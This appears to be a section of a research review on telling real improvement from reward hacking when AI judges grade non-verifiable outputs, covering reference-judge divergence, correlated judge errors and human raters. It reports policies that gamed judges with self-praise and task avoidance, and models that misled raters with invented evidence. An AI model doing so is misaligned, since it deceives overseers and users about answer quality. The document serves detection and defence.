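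## How to tell improvement from exploitation when quality cannot be checked

The advice to compare a training judge with a reference judge and stop when they diverge assumes that the reference judge is right. A friendly letter has no answer key to confirm this. Researchers usually diagnose one language model's errors with another language model, whose errors would also need diagnosing.

Developers could avoid the comparison by training on the better judge, but that usually costs too much. In *Rubric Dropout*, the reference judge cost 20 to 25 times as much per token as the training judge, so it graded the policy only at intervals.

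### What a reference judge can establish

At a given step of training, let $q$ be the average true quality of the policy's responses, $b$ the training judge's average bias and $c$ the reference judge's average bias. Ignoring random noise, the two average scores are

$$T = q + b, \qquad R = q + c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T - R = b - c.$$

Quality cancels out of the difference between the judges' scores, so a gap proves that at least one judge is biased, but not which one. If there is no gap, both judges may be right or both may be wrong by the same amount.

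We need separate evidence that the reference judge is better before we can conclude that the training judge is at fault. Mahmoud and colleagues have some, because they compared their panel with human experts. They still describe the panel as a stronger reference rather than the truth, and say it may share faults with the judges it checks.

### What diverging curves prove

*Rubric Dropout* avoids relying on the size of the gap and looks at how the scores change. If the reference judge has a fixed bias, the argument goes, its whole curve is too high or too low by a constant. A constant can't make the curve fall while the training score rises, so a fall must mean that quality has dropped. In symbols, the change in the reference score is

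$$\Delta R = \Delta q + \Delta c,$$

and if the bias is constant, $\Delta c$ is zero.

The argument is valid, but a judge's average bias can change even if the judge stays the same, because training changes the responses. The scores in this invented example are out of 10. In the first two rows, the training judge adds 2 points to any letter with bullet points and the reference judge subtracts 3. In the last two rows, both judges add 3 points to any letter that includes praise of its own quality.

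| Feature | Step | True quality | Letters with the feature | Training judge | Reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 200 | 6.0 | 10% | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Bullet points | 400 | 6.5 | 80% | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Self-praise | 200 | 6.0 | 10% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Self-praise | 400 | 4.5 | 80% | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The curves diverge with the bullet points exactly as they would under reward hacking, even though the letters have improved. When self-praise makes the letters worse, both curves still rise together.

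*Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its test can't rule out that the reference judge's errors change with the policy, and reports two further checks. The first looks at which criteria the training judge credits but the reference judge rejects, so it relies on the same reference judge and has the same limitation. The second found that late in training the policy's responses had become repetitive and followed a template. This check needs no judge, so it is better evidence that the policy had found a shortcut, though a response that follows a template is not necessarily worse for the reader.

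*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that a judge's error rate depends on which model wrote the responses. It is the source of the fall from 68% to 17% in correctly rejected answers that Gupta and Joshi cite. In the study, 15 models answered questions with known answers and then graded one another's work. When stronger models wrote the answers, the graders caught far fewer of the mistakes but accepted only slightly more of the correct answers. On answers from strong models, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a grader than a model with 7 billion parameters.

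To see what this could do to a reference curve, suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and the policy's accuracy falls from 50% to 40%. If the wrong answers also become as convincing as those in the study, the share that the judge accepts rises from 32% to 83%. The reference score then goes from 61% to 86% while the policy gets worse. (The accuracies are invented, and Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than one model during training.)

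This kind of drift makes a reference judge more lenient over time, which raises scores and can hide a real decline in quality. A falling reference score is therefore better evidence of harm than a rising score is of improvement, though the bullet-point example shows that even a fall needs a second check.

### A policy that fooled the reference judge too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) produced something very close to the self-praise case in real training. Their reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, all Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges learned by imitating the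 reference judge's written reasoning.

Before using the judges for training, Liu and colleagues measured how well each agreed with the reference judge on 738 responses. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference score late in training |
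|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement before training did not predict the outcome. The two judges with agreement of about 86 had opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement still led to reward hacking. Judges that didn't reason led to hacking at every size, although larger ones delayed it and let the policies reach a higher peak first. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent hacking.

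The policies trained with the two imitating judges passed the test of diverging curves. Their scores from the reference judge rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then climbed quickly. Liu and colleagues then read 100 responses from the best-scoring policy, which had started as Llama-3.1-8B. This policy consistently avoided the task and filled its responses with text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be and praised the response itself.

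These responses also worked on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In creative writing, the policy won 89.6% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which placed it above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general prompts. But a second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2% on those prompts and 90.8% in creative writing.

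The reference judge's instructions already included a rule against such responses, because early trials had produced them, but the rule did not help. Several rewrites of the instructions to target this pattern also failed.

The result has limits. The two Qwen policies did much worse on Arena-Hard. Training with reasoning judges of 1.7 billion parameters led to ordinary hacking, though it was milder than with non-reasoning judges of the same size. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI and date from 2025, so a newer judge or one from another developer might not have rated the same responses so highly.

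Mahmoud and colleagues found that a more accurate training judge led to far less exploitation, which supports the common view that stronger judges will solve the problem. Liu and colleagues' results fit a narrower claim, that a stronger judge removes the errors a reference judge can detect but leaves the errors that both make. Imitation may have made this worse, because a judge that copies the reference judge's reasoning probably also misses the same errors, and a policy that exploits them will then get undeserved high scores from both. Gupta and Joshi similarly interpret the result as hacking that moved to the reference judge.

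### How many votes a panel is worth

A trick that fools one judge may not fool several, so a panel seems a natural defence. How much it helps depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of $k$ judges all have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of judges has the same correlation $\varphi$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)\varphi\bigr).$$

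With $n$ independent judges, it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}.$$

Kohli (2026) estimates in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine leading judges provide about two independent votes. The judges, nine models from seven families, decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

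The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap across Kohli's four datasets.

Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped, because their errors were only slightly less correlated than those of judges from the same developer. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap, since the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

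Newer judges are more accurate but not more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.41 independent votes. A panel of 11 that mixed frontier models with small open ones counted as 3.83, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three. This count measures independence rather than accuracy, and extra independent votes don't help if they come from much weaker judges. The mixed panel did better on a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier models were less accurate.

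If the errors of the three reference judges used by Mahmoud and colleagues overlap as much as those Hossain and colleagues measured, rejection by all three is not much stronger evidence than rejection by one.

Both studies used fixed sets of short classifications or pairs of responses, so the correlations could differ for long, open-ended answers. Training against a panel probably makes the judges' shared mistakes matter more. A response that misleads every judge gets a higher reward than one that misleads a single judge, so training most strongly reinforces responses that exploit shared mistakes.

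### What human raters catch and miss

People's errors seem to overlap less. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison somewhat favours people because it treats the human majority's answer as correct.

Human rating is slow. A rater who spends three minutes on each response needs 48 minutes for a group of 16, so a training run with 20,000 prompts and one group per prompt would take 16,000 hours. Human raters can therefore check a sample from a few checkpoints but can't supply the reward for every response.

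Human raters can also be wrong, and training a model on their approval may make them wrong more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using 150 hours of raters' time. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

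Wen and colleagues compared the models before and after reinforcement learning. They used two reward models for the story questions, one trained on judgements of answers to such questions and one on general chatbot preferences.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
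| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed. The story model learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' tests. Raters agreed only moderately about programs, with a correlation of 0.63. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with results on the two simplest tests (0.59) than with full correctness (0.49).

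Later work has considerably weakened the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the story. The policy received only its beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise one, training could teach the policy little except how to sound convincing.

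They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer policy that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer policy, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not return. So the missing text explains why the policy didn't learn to answer correctly, but does not by itself explain the reward hacking.

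*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that shortened inputs are common in practice and that hiding the story imitates raters who have no time to read it. That fairly describes some rating work, such as judging a customer reply without access to the order. But it means the experiment provides evidence about raters who lack the facts, not about human feedback in general. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people.

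Asking raters about accuracy separately from how an answer makes them feel should also help. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared two chatbots on questions built on a misconception and reported that the more sycophantic one was more validating 90% of the time but more accurate only 23% of the time. A single question about which answer is better would mix accuracy with validation.

### Which sign detects which fault

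No single measurement covers every way in which a judge or rubric can fail, but the ones available in practice fail in different places.

| Sign | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference judge with the same rubric | Wrong verdicts by the training judge | Shared errors and missing criteria |
| Held-out exact checks | Overfitting to the trained constraints, and a loss of ability on hard constraints | Empty answers that pass, and every soft quality |
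| Judges given no rubric | Missing criteria and poor weights | Text written to mislead judges, and the judges' own tastes |
| Response length and repetition | Padding, templates and collapse into very short answers | False claims in answers of ordinary length |
| Expert reading of samples | Ignored requests, text aimed at the judge and false claims | Rare tricks, and facts the expert can't look up |

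**Held-out exact checks** are the only sign in the table whose results don't depend on a reader's interpretation. They work best for a policy trained on a judge's score, because that training doesn't reward passing them. In the CHERRL experiments, for example, a lower IFBench score revealed the harm from the planted self-praise bias. For a policy trained on exact checks, new constraint types reveal overfitting but not empty responses, since a response like "China" could pass those too.

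**Judges given no rubric** found that rubric training had harmed answers in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs. On a seven-point scale, overall quality fell in medicine by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. Better verdicts during training therefore reduced the harm, and the remaining drop is at least partly due to what the rubrics left out. But Liu and colleagues' policy fooled a judge without a rubric on Arena-Hard, so this kind of judge can also be exploited.

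Length and repetition take almost no compute to measure, so a developer can track them at every step to see when the policy's behaviour changes. A developer can also detect changes with an agent that reads training logs, like the one Wang, Hao and colleagues built, or by comparing the policy's probabilities with and without the rubric. None of these methods measures whether a change is an improvement, such as whether a longer letter is better.

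Reading samples is slow, but it detects the widest range of faults and exposed the deceptive policy. If a trick appears in 3% of responses, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including it, but if it appears in 0.5%, the chance is only 39%. Reading the highest-scoring responses should find a trick sooner, because undeserved high scores are concentrated there.

Experts can also test the assumption behind the diverging curves. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a scorer's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. To apply this to the reference judge, a designer could mix early and late responses and have experts label them without knowing which are which. If the judge's error rates stay the same and it shows no new preference for one style, a fall in its score probably reflects a real drop in quality. If it accepts more bad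 responses late in training, a rise in its score is weak evidence of improvement.

This takes far fewer labels than training a reward model, but a small sample is only enough to detect large changes. With 50 bad responses from each stage, a rise in the false-positive rate from 20% to 60% would be unmistakable, but a rise from 20% to 30% could easily be due to chance.
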